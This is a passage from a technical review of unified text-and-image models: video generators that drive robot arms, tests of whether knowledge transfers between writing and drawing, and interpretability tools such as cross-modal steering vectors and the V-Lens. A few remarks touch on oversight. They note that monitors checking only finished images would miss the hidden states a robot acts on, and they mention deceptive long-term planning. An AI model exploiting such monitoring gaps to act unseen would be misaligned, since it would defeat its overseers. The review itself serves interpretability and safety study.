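One way for a robot to choose its movements is to predict what the scene will look like if the task succeeds, then work out which movements lead from the present scene to the predicted one. Roboticists call the second step inverse dynamics. An image or video generator is an obvious choice for making the prediction.

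*π0.7 (2026)* describes a robot controller that follows generated pictures of the near future, called subgoal images. The model that draws them started out as BAGEL and learned to draw the last frame of a recorded segment of a task. Its developers added web data and videos of people to give it knowledge that robot recordings lack. A subgoal image can be much more specific than an instruction like "pick up the pan" because it can show where to hold the pan, such as by the handle. It also gives an observer some idea of what the robot is about to attempt.

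In that system, one network draws and another moves the robot. *Thinking in Text and Images (2026)* instead adapts the smaller version of Show-o2 to do both. The transformer writes a caption and draws a keyframe for each stage of a task, and the program stores these as a plan. During execution, a special action token attends to the current camera view, the instruction and the stored plan, and a small network converts the token's hidden state into a motor command. The same transformer is involved in writing, drawing and acting, which contradicts the claims that image generators have separate weights and that they don't act. *ThinkingVLA (2026)* also generates text and images by the same process. One autoregressive model produces a subgoal in words, then image tokens for the predicted scene, then its reasoning about the action.

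In *MachEmbodied-U0 (2026)*, an understanding expert writes out subtasks and marks where to touch an object, while a generation expert predicts future images and robot actions together. A researcher who examined only the understanding expert would miss the part that produces the movements. This design is perhaps the hardest to reconcile with the view that the language half of a model is the half to worry about.

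### How mimic-video controls a robot

In *mimic-video*, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues built a robot controller on Cosmos-Predict2, an open video generator with 2 billion weights. They adapted the generator to 200 hours of robot video, froze it, and trained a separate action decoder of about 500 million weights. The decoder learned to sort packages from only 1 hour 33 minutes of demonstrations, and to put a measuring tape away in a box from 2 hours 14 minutes.

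To choose its next movements, the program gives the video network an instruction, the recent camera frames and pure noise in place of the future frames. It runs the network once, only as far as a chosen layer, and takes the hidden states h from there. The action decoder then starts with random numbers in place of movements and refines them by flow matching:

Aₜ₋ₛ = Aₜ − s · π(Aₜ, q, h, t)

This is the formula for generating an image, with a sequence of movements A in place of the grid of pixels. Here π is the decoder and q is the robot's current joint state. When t reaches 0, the robot carries out the movements and the program starts again with new camera frames. The program never turns the predicted video into pictures.

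The table gives success rates, in per cent, for a robot with two arms and dexterous hands. The DiT-Block policy is a smaller controller trained for a single task, and the π0.5-style controller has a vision-language model instead of the video generator.

| Controller | Packing | Package handover |
|---|---|---|
| DiT-Block policy | 11.0 | 30.0 |
| DiT-Block policy with extra cameras on the wrists | 42.6 | 74.1 |
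| π0.5-style controller | 22.2 | 60.7 |
| mimic-video | 72.2 | 92.6 |

These differences are large, but the π0.5-style controller is a reconstruction that lacks the original's extensive robot training. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, mimic-video averaged 93.9% and the π0.5-style controller 85.9%, while OpenVLA-OFT, which was also trained on data from other robots, reached 96.9%. The video-based decoder matched the π0.5-style controller's best LIBERO result with only a tenth of the demonstrations, but it used about 69 times as much computation per training update.

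Pai and colleagues also tested whether the controller depends on the video model's prediction by giving the decoder hidden states computed from the actual future frames of an expert demonstration. The success rate rose to nearly 100%. So the decoder is good at turning a correct prediction into movements, and the controller fails mostly because the video model predicts the wrong future.

Pai and colleagues then varied how far the program denoised the video before reading the hidden states. On average, the robot did best with a single pass from pure noise, even though more denoising produces a clearer prediction. They suggest that finished predictions contain errors unlike anything in the decoder's training data. Adjusting the noise level separately for each task raised the average on another simulated benchmark from 46.9% to 56.3%.

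After one pass, a diffusion model's estimate of the picture is still blurry, but its hidden states evidently contain enough information about the coming seconds to guide two robot hands. This is a strong reason to study a video generator's hidden states directly. The researchers finished denoising some predictions to illustrate the robot's plans, but the robot acted without that step, so anyone monitoring only finished pictures would have had no images to check.

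### From mimic-video to FLUX 3

The company mimic robotics, which employs several of the researchers, has since added the same kind of decoder to an early version of FLUX 3. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 x mimic*, the combined system, FLUX-mimic, reacts in 101 milliseconds, and Audi has been testing and deploying it for jobs such as fitting electronic units and handling flexible seals and cables. If the robot misses a grasp, it tries again.

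mimic reports that FLUX-mimic succeeded 95% of the time at placing soft parts in a tray, compared with 55% for an adapted π0.5 and 70% for a controller trained heavily on that one task. These figures appear in Air Street Press' *FLUX 3*, whose publisher has invested in Black Forest Labs. When mimic froze the original networks and trained only the action decoders, FLUX-mimic remained competitive and the π0.5 version never succeeded. The video generator must already have learned much of what the task required, which is less surprising because its training included hundreds of thousands of hours of people and robots handling objects. All these results come from the companies, and Black Forest Labs' chart of success rates covers only 20 trials for each model.

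Black Forest Labs also trained FLUX 3 itself to predict actions. Ratings of its videos fell by up to 10% at first but recovered fully after 3,500 training steps. Black Forest Labs takes this as a sign that one network can handle both video and actions without a lasting loss of performance. The result supports that, at least for video quality.

These controllers act in a limited sense. People set the goal, the movements cover a few seconds at a time, and the decoders learned by imitating demonstrations. This is not the long-term, possibly deceptive planning that Kokotajlo had in mind when he asked what anyone could learn about alignment from DALL·E. The controllers also do not work well everywhere. *RAP-WAM (2026)* reports that a controller built on a video model succeeded 89% of the time across 15 tasks on real robots, but averaged only 12.85% and 15.62% on the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark.

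It is also unsettled whether a finished video generator is the best starting point for a robot controller. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control (2026)* argues for training a model on video and actions together from the beginning, so that it learns to predict only forwards in time. Such a controller would still use one network to predict both what the robot will see and what it should do, but it wouldn't be a converted image generator.

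## Whether understanding and generating images draw on the same knowledge

One transformer can write, draw and control a robot but keep what it has learned for each task separate. Researchers call reading a picture or a question and answering in text "understanding", and producing a picture "generation". When a model answers correctly in text but draws the wrong picture, a good test has to show whether it failed to use its knowledge in generating the image or is just bad at drawing.

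### The same question in words and in pictures

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 646 questions that a model can answer in text or with an image. One asks for a photo of whoever wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, without naming García Márquez. Another shows three ducks and two birds and asks the model to swap the numbers. GPT-5 mini marked the answers and agreed with people on 92% of a sample of 200.

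On world knowledge, BAGEL was right 88.2% of the time in words, 58.5% in pictures and 52.2% in both. If success in words had no bearing on success in pictures, the overlap would be:

0.882 × 0.585 = 0.516

The actual overlap is barely larger than this calculation predicts. For OmniGen2 it is slightly smaller (29.9% against a predicted 30.6%), and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image it matches the prediction exactly (59.2%). So the questions these models fail when answering with pictures aren't especially likely to be the ones they fail when answering in words. This is consistent with separate stores of knowledge, but also with a single store and unreliable drawing, since trouble drawing a recognisable face would produce the same pattern of errors.

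Getting the same questions right in text and in images wouldn't prove that a model uses the same knowledge for both. On reasoning questions, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 was right in both forms 51.0% of the time, well above the 40.9% expected by chance. But some questions are harder for all models, so two unrelated models would also tend to fail on the same ones. In the published examples, the text answers in OpenAI's entry come from a different model, GPT-5 mini.

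Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, tried to measure drawing ability separately. They took 2,164 questions from nine text benchmarks and asked each model to answer in text, or with a picture of the answer written in white on black. As a control, they gave the model the answer and asked it only to draw the words. The table shows average correctness scores out of 100.

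| Model | Answer in text | Answer written in a picture | Given answer copied into a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 77.0 | 0.2 | 11.3 |
| Emu3 | 46.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Janus-Pro | 56.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-Image | – | 6.5 | 48.4 |

Scores in the last two columns hardly correlate from question to question, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to connect reasoning with drawing and that poor drawing isn't the cause. In most rows the control undermines this conclusion, because a model that can't copy an answer it is given won't manage to write one it has worked out, and scores that are nearly all zero can't correlate with much. Qwen-Image provides better evidence because it copied about half of the answers but could rarely supply them, even though a Qwen language model reads its prompts. Jiang and colleagues class it as an image generator, so their best evidence for the gap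 comes from the classic pipeline.

### Sums, symbols and invented people

*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler pictures for a cleaner test. Some prompts in its set of synthetic tasks, UniSandbox, ask for a number of objects given by arithmetic, such as 3 − 2 erasers, and the answer is never more than six. Others give rules, such as that A stands for 1 and 1 stands for a cat, and ask for the animal that A stands for. These symbol puzzles come in pairs with the same rules but different answers, and a model has to get both right. To grade each picture, a vision-language model captions it, then compares only the caption with the correct answer.

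BAGEL averaged 3% on these tasks and Qwen-Image 5%. Janus-Pro averaged 2%, as did BLIP3o, an open model that passes a language model's output to a diffusion network. None of them solved any symbol puzzle with more than one step. With the same weights, BAGEL averaged 51% when it wrote out its reasoning before drawing (chain-of-thought), scoring 75% on the one-step puzzles and 23% on the hardest arithmetic. BAGEL could evidently do many of the sums and draw the objects, but it had to put the answer into words before drawing it.

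The scores of zero are odd, because picking one of the two objects at random would solve a quarter of the pairs. They probably result from the marking, which failed any picture that contained two kinds of object or any letters or symbols. A model that painted everything the prompt mentioned would therefore score zero. That behavior would fit Niu and colleagues' description of these models as matching keywords to pixels.

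Niu and colleagues also tried to make the written reasoning unnecessary. They had BAGEL solve problems with chain-of-thought, check its own pictures and discard the bad ones. They then deleted the reasoning and trained BAGEL to go straight from prompt to picture. After 5,000 examples of the easiest arithmetic, its score without written reasoning rose from 7% to 29% on those problems and from 4% to 16% on the hardest. Training directly on hard symbol puzzles failed because BAGEL learned to draw the same one of the two objects every time. Starting with easy puzzles and working up raised its scores from zero to 64%, 46% and 27% on the three levels. So the architecture doesn't prevent BAGEL from applying reasoning to a picture without writing it out first, though ordinary training seems to do little to encourage this.

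To test whether models can use newly learned facts when generating images, Niu and colleagues invented ten people. One of them, Kaelorix, is a blond boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers. The researchers trained models on 40 text questions and answers about each person, and accepted a training run only if the model then answered every text question correctly, so a wrong picture could not be explained by the model not knowing the facts. One of the models, BAGEL, succeeded 6% of the time overall when asked for pictures such as a portrait of Kaelorix or his favourite fruit, and 44% of the time with chain-of-thought.

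BLIP3o did best without chain-of-thought, at 16%. Its image network receives the prompt through a row of extra positions called queries, and Niu and colleagues converted the hidden states at those positions into word probabilities. When the prompt involved Kaelorix's fruit, the middle queries favoured attributes such as "child", and the later ones favoured "strawberry". The model seems to look up the answer in stages without writing any words. This is an interesting hint about design, but a 16% success rate on ten invented people is weak evidence for it.

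Even with chain-of-thought, BAGEL scored only 15% when working backwards from a person's preferences to their portrait. Language models have a similar weakness in text alone, called the reversal curse: after learning that A is B, they often fail to infer that B is A. Some apparent gaps between words and pictures may therefore be ordinary failures of language models.

### Editing a fact in the text weights

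Knowledge editing changes a few of a model's weights so that it answers one question differently, for example by saying that apples are blue. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) made 2,971 such edits with three methods. They then asked for pictures without mentioning the new fact, and a vision-language model checked whether the pictures showed it. Edits to relations, such as a person's job, changed the text answer up to 92% of the time. Across all edits, the new fact appeared in at most 18.5% of pictures. That result came from BLIP3o, with a method that changed 76.3% of its text answers.

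The three models in this study, BLIP3o, OmniGen2 and Ovis-U1, pass a language model's hidden states to a separate diffusion network. An edit to the language model can affect the picture only through those hidden states. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model such as HunyuanImage 3.0, which generates both text and images with the same transformer.

The edits were also shallower than the 92% success rate suggests. Gao and colleagues counted a text edit as successful if the model produced the correct first token after the edited sentence. When a prompt put the same object in a realistic scene, text success on attribute edits fell by roughly 70%. Many edits had changed the model's response to one sentence but little of what it would say about the object elsewhere, so it isn't surprising that the pictures stayed the same.

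Chain-of-thought helped here too, though unevenly. With its best editing method, Ovis-U1 gave the new answer 72% of the time, and the new fact appeared in its reasoning 54% of the time. Its images showed the fact 28% of the time, up from 10% without reasoning. The fact appeared in BLIP3o's reasoning about as often, but its image results improved by less than one point. Some of the remaining failures must come from difficulty in drawing the fact or in checking whether the image shows it. For example, a new shape is hard to draw, and a picture of a book rarely shows who wrote it.

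Gao and colleagues looked for the bottleneck by comparing the image network's input before and after an edit, using one minus the cosine similarity (zero means the same direction). In Ovis-U1 the difference was 0.018 for a direct request and 0.154 when the model reasoned first. An edit big enough to change the next word barely changed the input to the image network. Ovis-U1 also compresses the hidden states before they reach that network, which may filter out part of the edit. A larger change isn't sufficient, though, since edits changed BLIP3o's hidden states much more and most of its pictures still showed the old fact.

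Wang and colleagues got a similar result by fine-tuning models on about 100 new or altered associations, such as a microwave oven relabelled as a rice cooker. Training on text answers barely changed the pictures the models generated, and vice versa. Separate weights can't fully explain this, because one of the models, Show-o (the predecessor of Show-o2), uses a single transformer for both understanding and generating images. The reversal curse might explain it. The text training goes from a picture to a word, and drawing goes from a word to a picture, so the model had to reverse the association as well as change the kind of output.

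Facts may also be a special case. Zeng and colleagues found that in models that share weights between text and images, adding the same steering vector can shift both towards a concept such as happiness. A model could use the same direction for "happy" in both and still fail to look up Kaelorix's favourite fruit when it draws.

### Visual detail that the text answers don't use

The gap also runs in the other direction. *What Generation Knows* (Ru, Lian and colleagues, 2026) found that the generation side of a model contains visual detail that its text answers miss. The study used 2,084 pairs of pictures that differ in one small respect, such as an object, an attribute, a number or a spatial relation. For each pair, the researchers made a control picture with an equally large change in pixel values in the same region. They measured how much more strongly each side of the model responded to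 the meaningful change than to the control.

The generation side was more sensitive in all four categories and all six models. Scrambling the layout of the pictures reduced this advantage every time, which suggests that the extra information is largely about where things are.

Ru and colleagues then compressed the generation side's representation into 256 tokens and trained the model to use them while answering. Ordinary fine-tuning raised BAGEL's average on five tests of visual understanding from 49.7 to 53.6, while fine-tuning with the extra tokens raised it to 59.6. Janus-Pro and a smaller model, Lance, also improved, and the method beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 15 comparisons. The generation side's representation contained useful information that the models hadn't been using by default.

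This doesn't quite show that learning to generate images improves a model's understanding of them. In BAGEL and Janus-Pro, the SigLIP encoder discards much of the detail before the understanding side receives it, so the advantage could come mostly from the difference in encoders. The method also added new weights and a stage of training on a million images, which could have contributed.

### Competition between the two tasks

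Joint training might keep the two abilities apart because they need different things from the same layers. *AIA* (2025), a paper also known as *Architecture Decoupling Is Not All You Need*, looked for such a conflict in attention. When a model is drawing, the paper measures how much the image positions draw on the text at each layer l:

Iₗ = (1 / HQ) Σₕ Σ_q Σₖ aₗ(h, q, k)

The measure is the share of attention that image positions give to the text prompt, averaged over all image positions and all attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation). If there are two heads, and one gives 30% of its attention to the prompt and the other gives 50%, the value is 0.4. When the model answers a question about a picture, the measure is instead the share of attention that text positions give to the image.

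Averaged over 100 samples, the two measures moved in opposite directions, so layers that relied heavily on the other modality for one task tended to rely on it less for the other task. This held for Emu3, Janus-Pro and BAGEL, in which the two tasks have progressively more separate weights. The more separate the weights were, the more each curve looked like that of a model built for one task. On this account, separate weights let each task settle into the pattern that suits it but don't remove the conflict between the tasks.

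The paper tested the idea by adding a training penalty that pushed attention towards the patterns of strong models, without changing the architecture. Emu3's score rose from 0.60 to 0.67 on GenEval and from 31.6 to 35.7 on MMMU. Janus-Pro gained much less, rising from 0.80 to 0.81 on GenEval and from 40.7 to 42.1 on MMMU. Ordinary distillation, which trained Janus-Pro to imitate other models' outputs or hidden states, lowered most of its scores, so the gains don't seem to come from imitation in general.

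The measure shows how much attention passes between text and image, but not which facts pass with it. The reference pattern for drawing came from HunyuanImage 3.0, so a shared transformer can evidently learn it too. The paper also raises the possibility that opposite patterns are the right behaviour for a unified model, in which case they would be a division of labour that doesn't need fixing.

Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, tested for interference more directly. They started every model from the same 1.7-billion-weight language model, without pretrained vision components, and compared training on one task with training on both. The first two columns of scores are for understanding and the last two for generation. GenEval2 checks the content of pictures, and HPSv3 estimates human preference.

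| Design | Training | Documents and charts | Visual and spatial detail | GenEval2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transformer for everything | One task each | 71.96 | 60.72 | 51.16 | 7.05 |
| One transformer for everything | Both | 72.12 | 61.77 | 51.03 | 5.92 |
| Separate weights for all images | One task each | 66.84 | 59.54 | 57.55 | 7.72 |
| Separate weights for all images | Both | 62.11 | 57.49 | 63.47 | 7.97 |
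| Separate weights only for images being generated | Both | 72.09 | 62.38 | 63.96 | 7.90 |

With one transformer, joint training helped understanding a little but made the generated images worse. With separate weights for all images, it made understanding worse and the generated images better. The design in the last row, which resembles SenseNova-U1, beat the closest single-task models in every column. However, it was also trained on an extra task, reconstructing images from partly masked copies, so the design may not explain all of its advantage.

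Even where performance on one task suffered, training on that task still improved the hidden states used for the other. In the single transformer, generation training made object categories and depth easier to predict from the hidden states for input pictures. In the design with separate weights for all images, training on understanding brought the hidden states for generated pictures closer to those for their captions. The tasks can evidently provide useful information for each other while competing for weights.

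### When the two abilities help each other

Wu and colleagues used the last design in the table and looked for subjects in which understanding and generating images should need the same knowledge. Vector graphics are the clearest example, because the same icon exists as a picture and as the code that draws it. They trained one model to turn icons into code, another to turn code into icons, and a third to do both. Training on both tasks raised the score for writing code from 80.6 to 81.7 and the score for drawing from 80.2 to 86.5. The third model was also better at answering written questions about how an icon would look, given only its code, so it could use something it learned by drawing when it answered in text.

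Results on geometry were more mixed. Training the model to generate and edit diagrams raised its score on one set of geometry problems from 59.9 to 65.4. But when Wu and colleagues trained it to describe the same diagrams in writing instead, it still reached 63.6, so most of the gain came from seeing more diagrams. On a second set, description did slightly better than drawing. Drawing had a clear advantage on MathVerse, a broader mathematics test, with 63.2 against 59.1. Joint training also improved scores on eight of nine tests of 3D spatial understanding, though without a similar control for the extra data.

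Wu and colleagues then compared one unified model with a pipeline of separate models on picture edits that require reasoning. All the models started from the same weights and were trained on the same examples. In the pipeline, one model worked out what to change and wrote an instruction, and another carried it out. The unified model did both steps. It scored 18.9% on RISEBench, against 16.7% for the pipeline, and 68.3 against 66.5 on KRIS-Bench, a similar test. The RISEBench percentages fit a test of 360 edits, which would make the unified model's lead only eight edits, and the pipeline did better on the logical ones. The results are therefore modest evidence for using one model for both steps. They give no evidence that knowledge can reach the picture without words, because the unified model also wrote an instruction before drawing.

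Joint training seems most likely to lead to shared knowledge when both tasks depend on the same structure and the model is trained in both directions, as with icons and their code. Tasks with different needs interfere with each other when they have to use the same weights, at least in small models. For single facts, the two abilities mostly coexist without sharing knowledge. A model that learned something from text will often fail to draw it unless it first writes it down, and the picture then depends on that text much as it would on a user's prompt.

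## Shared concepts inside unified models

Individual facts mostly don't transfer from a model's text to its pictures, but a general concept such as happiness could still have one representation for both. A model's outputs can't settle this, because a model with two separate representations of happiness would also write cheerful stories and draw smiling faces. Researchers have to examine the hidden states or, better, change them and see how the output changes. Two experiments from autumn 2026 did this. Zeng and colleagues took a direction that represents a concept in text and added it to the hidden states of a picture, and also tried the reverse. Braun and colleagues took a hidden state from the middle of a question and had the model's own image generator draw it.

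### Signs that text and images stay apart

Earlier studies gave little reason to expect shared concepts. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared hidden states for 10,000 photographs and their captions using cosine similarity, which is 0 for two vectors at right angles. In Chameleon, the median similarity between image and text states stayed below 0.10 at every layer. In a version of Emu3 fine-tuned for both tasks, it started at about 0.2 and fell to zero by the last layers. When they clustered the hidden states, every cluster in these two models contained only text or only images.

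Information also passes from image to text through few tokens in these models. In some of Chameleon's early layers, 40 to 50% of the attention from text to image goes to a single token, the marker that ends the image. Blocking attention to that marker hurt the model's captions more than blocking attention to all the image tokens. Models adapted from existing language models behaved differently. In Janus, the predecessor of Janus-Pro, text and image states mixed in the later layers, and information travelled through many image tokens. Training on both kinds of data from scratch may therefore cause some of the separation between text and image states.

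Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the components of models instead of their hidden states in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. They gave three models the same tasks in words and in pictures, such as counting the bananas in a list or in an image. For each version, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that preserves more than 80% of the model's performance. On average, the circuits for words and pictures shared only 18% of their components. All three models read images but can't generate them, so this is indirect evidence about unified models.

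Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts between the two circuits. The circuits shared only 12% of their components in the parts that process the question and 38% in the parts that produce the answer, but swapping either part made little difference to performance. Performance fell sharply only when they swapped the parts that process the list or the image itself. Different components can evidently do the same job, so low overlap doesn't show that the concepts are different.

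The closest precedent for transferring steering vectors was a study of BAGEL by Yu Wang and Sharon Li. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, vectors from text worked well on images, but vectors from images had trouble changing text. BAGEL uses separate weights to generate text and images, which could explain part of the difficulty. Wang and Li also built both kinds of vector from minimal text inputs and tested them on short answers to questions, where a change in mood or style is hard to see.

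### Moving a steering vector between text and images

Zeng and colleagues used UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid because all three predict text and image tokens with one transformer. To build a vector for happiness from text, they wrote 100 pairs of sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and took the hidden state of the last token in each. To build one from images, they generated 100 pictures and edited each in two directions, so that the same person looked happy in one version and sad in the other. They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each picture. At layer l, the steering vector is the average difference within the pairs:

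vₗ = (1/100) · Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the hidden state for the happy member of pair i, and hᵢ⁻ is the one for the sad member. Anything the two have in common, such as being about a chef, cancels out. The researchers scaled each vector to a length of 1 and added it to the hidden state of every token that the model generated:

h′ₗ = hₗ + α · v̂ₗ

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes towards sadness. To test transfer, they added the text vector to image tokens, or the image vector to text tokens, without adapting it. They added vectors in four neighbouring layers, or eight in Emu3.5, which has about twice as many layers.

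They tested eight concepts with 20 neutral prompts each. Gemini 3.7 Flash compared every steered output with an unsteered one and chose, for example, which was happier. Half the time, on average, it was asked which was sadder instead, so it couldn't score well just by noticing that one output looked damaged. Ties counted as failures. Gemini's judgments agreed reasonably well with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

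Plotting the success rate against the steering strength gives a curve. The area under it, AUC, is 1 if steering succeeds on every prompt at every strength. Recovery is the AUC of the transferred vector divided by that of a vector native to the output:

recovery on images = AUC(text → image) / AUC(image → image)

recovery on text = AUC(image → text) / AUC(text → text)

If a vector from images scores 0.8 on images and a vector from text scores 0.6, the text vector recovers 75% of the effect.

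In UniAR's middle layers, transferred vectors recovered 84% of the effect on images and 74% on text. The table gives the figures by concept. The last column is the cosine similarity between the text and image vectors. Two random directions would usually have a similarity between −0.03 and 0.03.

| Concept | Recovery on images | Recovery on text | Similarity of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (happy or sad) | 105% | 99% | 0.47 |
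| Age | 129% | 74% | 0.31 |
| Cleanness | 94% | 92% | 0.20 |
| Chaos | 77% | 90% | 0.14 |
| Size | 73% | 18% | −0.02 |
| Distance | 85% | 96% | 0.03 |
| Left or right | 7% | – | −0.02 |
| Colour (red or blue) | 100% | 47% | 0.60 |

Left–right position lowers the average for images, which would be 95% without it. It doesn't count towards the average for text, because even a vector built from text barely shifted UniAR's writing towards one side. The method may also be badly suited to this concept. Averaging over a whole picture discards much of the information about where things are, and adding the same vector to every patch is an odd way to produce an object on the left. But an image vector did move objects sideways somewhat in UniAR, so the averaging can't have removed all of that information.

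Emu3.5 and Liquid have even higher average recoveries on images, at 110% and 120%, which Zeng and colleagues attribute mostly to weak image vectors. In the middle layers, those vectors had an AUC of only 0.44 and 0.43 on images, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. A text vector with an AUC of 0.5 would therefore have a recovery of 114% in Emu3.5 and 60% in UniAR, despite working equally well in both. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, it's better to build a vector from text even to steer images.

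Recovery on text in these models was more uneven. It averaged 59% at the middle layers and 87% at later ones in Emu3.5, and 39% and 91% in Liquid.

Recovery also doesn't account for how strongly the researchers had to steer the model. They tested each vector up to roughly the strength at which outputs broke down. When steering images, that limit was higher for text vectors than for image vectors, at 15 versus 10 in UniAR and 5 versus 1.5 in Emu3.5. Strong steering degrades outputs, especially text. At the strength where the effect on text peaked, fluency had fallen to about three quarters of its normal level.

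### Formal pictures and blurry prose

In UniAR, concepts that belong mainly to language can also change images. Zeng and colleagues built a vector from pairs of formal and colloquial sentences, such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". Adding it to image tokens put people in suits, stacked laundry neatly and replaced casual shoes with dress shoes, though none of the prompts mentioned formality. A vector built from English sentences and their French translations gave houses mansard roofs and filled posters with French-looking words that don't exist.

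The reverse sometimes worked too. A vector built from sharp and heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures made UniAR's writing short and vague. One description shrank from 65 words to 36 and included "I'm not sure what I'm doing". Other vectors of the same magnitude, including random ones, left answers at 57 to 73 words, so the brevity wasn't just a side effect of steering.

These are selected examples, and Zeng and colleagues also report failures. A vector for camera height changed pictures cleanly but hardly affected text. After "The shot was taken from", it raised the probability of "below" from 3.7% to 12.8% but never made it the most likely next word. A vector for English and Chinese mostly added lettering to images.

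The successful examples suggest that the shared directions capture more than the difference between the paired sentences used to find them. The sentence pairs don't mention clothes, but formal language and formal dress go together in the world and so, presumably, in the training data. The French vector also made people look more feminine. A safety researcher who steers a model's pictures with a vector from text may therefore change more than intended.

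### How separate regions can share directions

Text and image states can lie far apart and still change in the same way when a concept changes. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for the medium and one for the mood:

- Happy sentence: (10, 1)
- Sad sentence: (10, −1)
- Happy image: (−10, 1)
- Sad image: (−10, −1)

The happy image is 20 units from the happy sentence and only 2 from the sad image, so a clustering program would group these states by medium rather than mood. But subtracting the sad state from the happy one gives (0, 2) for both text and images, so a steering vector computed from either medium would work perfectly on the other.

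The pattern is less clear in UniAR. In its middle layers, the average happy image is 53 times closer to the average sad image than to the average happy sentence. Its image and text vectors for happiness nevertheless have a similarity of 0.47, about 30 standard deviations above what random directions would give. The steering result doesn't conflict with the finding by Serra and colleagues, because they measured where the hidden states are, and steering tests the effect of moving them.

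Similar directions can't be the whole explanation. UniAR's two vectors for distance are almost at right angles (similarity 0.03), yet each works well in the other medium. At a strength of 15, the text vector moves an image token only 0.45 units (15 × 0.03) in the image vector's direction. That seems far too little to bring an object closer, so the text vector probably works in some other way. Later layers might produce the same result from two different directions, much as Nikankin and colleagues found different components performing the same function.

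The correlation between vector similarity and transfer also varied by model. In UniAR, the text vector worked better on images when the two vectors were more similar (a rank correlation of 0.76), but similarity hardly predicted transfer into text (0.17). In Emu3.5 and Liquid, similarity predicted transfer into text but not into images.

Some of UniAR's alignment may come from its language-aligned image tokens. In Emu3.5, whose tokens mainly reproduce pixels, the paired text and image vectors had almost no similarity except for colour. But text vectors still steered its images, so the model must have learned some connection between text and images without language-aligned tokens.

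Sharing weights probably helps. Kang (2026) tested whether training a skill in understanding images also improves the same skill in generating them, and the reverse. The gains transferred consistently in models with one shared transformer and one visual encoder, but little or not at all in more loosely connected designs. Kang tested training rather than steering, but the finding fits the difference between the results for UniAR and BAGEL.

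The location of the shared directions is less clear. *Uni-X* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that text and images produce conflicting updates to shared weights mostly in the first and last layers, and less in the middle, where representations become more abstract. In all three models that Zeng and colleagues tested, text vectors steered images best from the middle layers. But image vectors steered text best from early layers in UniAR and from late layers in the other two.

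Steering is also an easier test than Gao and colleagues' fact editing. It supplies the concept directly to every token the model generates, so the model doesn't have to retrieve it while drawing.

### Having a model draw its own hidden states

Steering requires choosing a concept in advance, but it would often be more useful to find out what a hidden state contains. Diffusion Lens, a method that Michael Toker and colleagues published in 2024, did this for the classic image pipeline. It passed hidden states from intermediate layers of the text encoder to the diffusion model, which generated images of what the encoder had represented by that layer. The method could only show how a text encoder processes an image prompt.

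The V-Lens of Braun and colleagues extends the idea to unified models, which can also answer questions. Their main example is the question "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" The models they tested answered "Africa" without writing the word "elephant". To check whether the concept of an elephant still appears in the computation, V-Lens runs the model on the question and copies the hidden state of the word "animal" at some layer. It then starts a separate request, "a photo of a thing", and replaces the hidden state of "thing" with the copied one. The remaining layers process the request as usual, and the image generator draws an elephant, even though the word "animal" alone doesn't specify one.

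The program takes a hidden state from layer ℓ but always inserts it at a fixed layer R, and hidden states at different layers have different typical values. A rescaling step corrects for this:

x = h − μ_ℓ

v = μ_R + s_R · Dx / ‖Dx‖, with D = σ_R / σ_ℓ for each coordinate

Here μ is the average hidden state at a layer, σ is the spread of each coordinate around that average, and s_R is the typical distance of a hidden state from the average at layer R. For example, if h = (6, 4) and μ_ℓ = (5, 2), then x = (1, 2). If the first coordinate varies three times as much at layer R as at layer ℓ, and the second twice as much, Dx is (3, 4), which has length 5. If s_R is 10, scaling Dx to that length gives (6, 8). The program then adds μ_R = (20, 10) and inserts the result, (26, 18).

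All these averages and spreads come from ordinary passages of text, so the V-Lens needs no training. Braun and colleagues chose R by inserting the hidden states of 12 plainly named objects, such as a piano, and taking the latest layer at which the model still drew all of them. R was layer 8 of 28 in BAGEL and layer 27 of 28 in Show-o2.

The V-Lens and steering test different kinds of sharing. An image generator always works from the hidden states of its prompt, and the V-Lens puts the copied state where a prompt word would go. A picture of an elephant shows that a hidden state computed for answering a question is also in a form the generator can use. It doesn't show that image tokens represent elephants in the same way as text tokens. Because the copied state takes the place of a prompt word, the method works in BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 even though they generate images with separate weights.

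### How often the right picture appears

Braun and colleagues used three vision-language models as judges to identify the main subject of each picture. A reading counted as correct if at least two judges recognised the intended object in at least two of three attempts to draw it. Three people each checked a sample of 600 pictures and agreed with the judges on at least 88% of them.

The main test used new questions that described an object without naming it. The V-Lens recovered the object for an average of 33% of the questions the models had answered correctly, with 50% for Show-o2, 29% for BAGEL and 21% for SenseNova-U1. These figures are fairly generous, because a question counted as a success if any of about a dozen combinations of word and layer produced the right picture. Putting only the word into the drawing request, without its hidden state, scored 3%, and the last step of Diffusion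 Lens, adapted to these models, scored 11%.

Copying the hidden state without rescaling scored 25% on this test. The full method did better only in Show-o2, where it recovered 15 objects instead of 8. In BAGEL and SenseNova-U1, the two methods recovered the same number. Rescaling therefore helps in some models, but most of the information is accessible without it.

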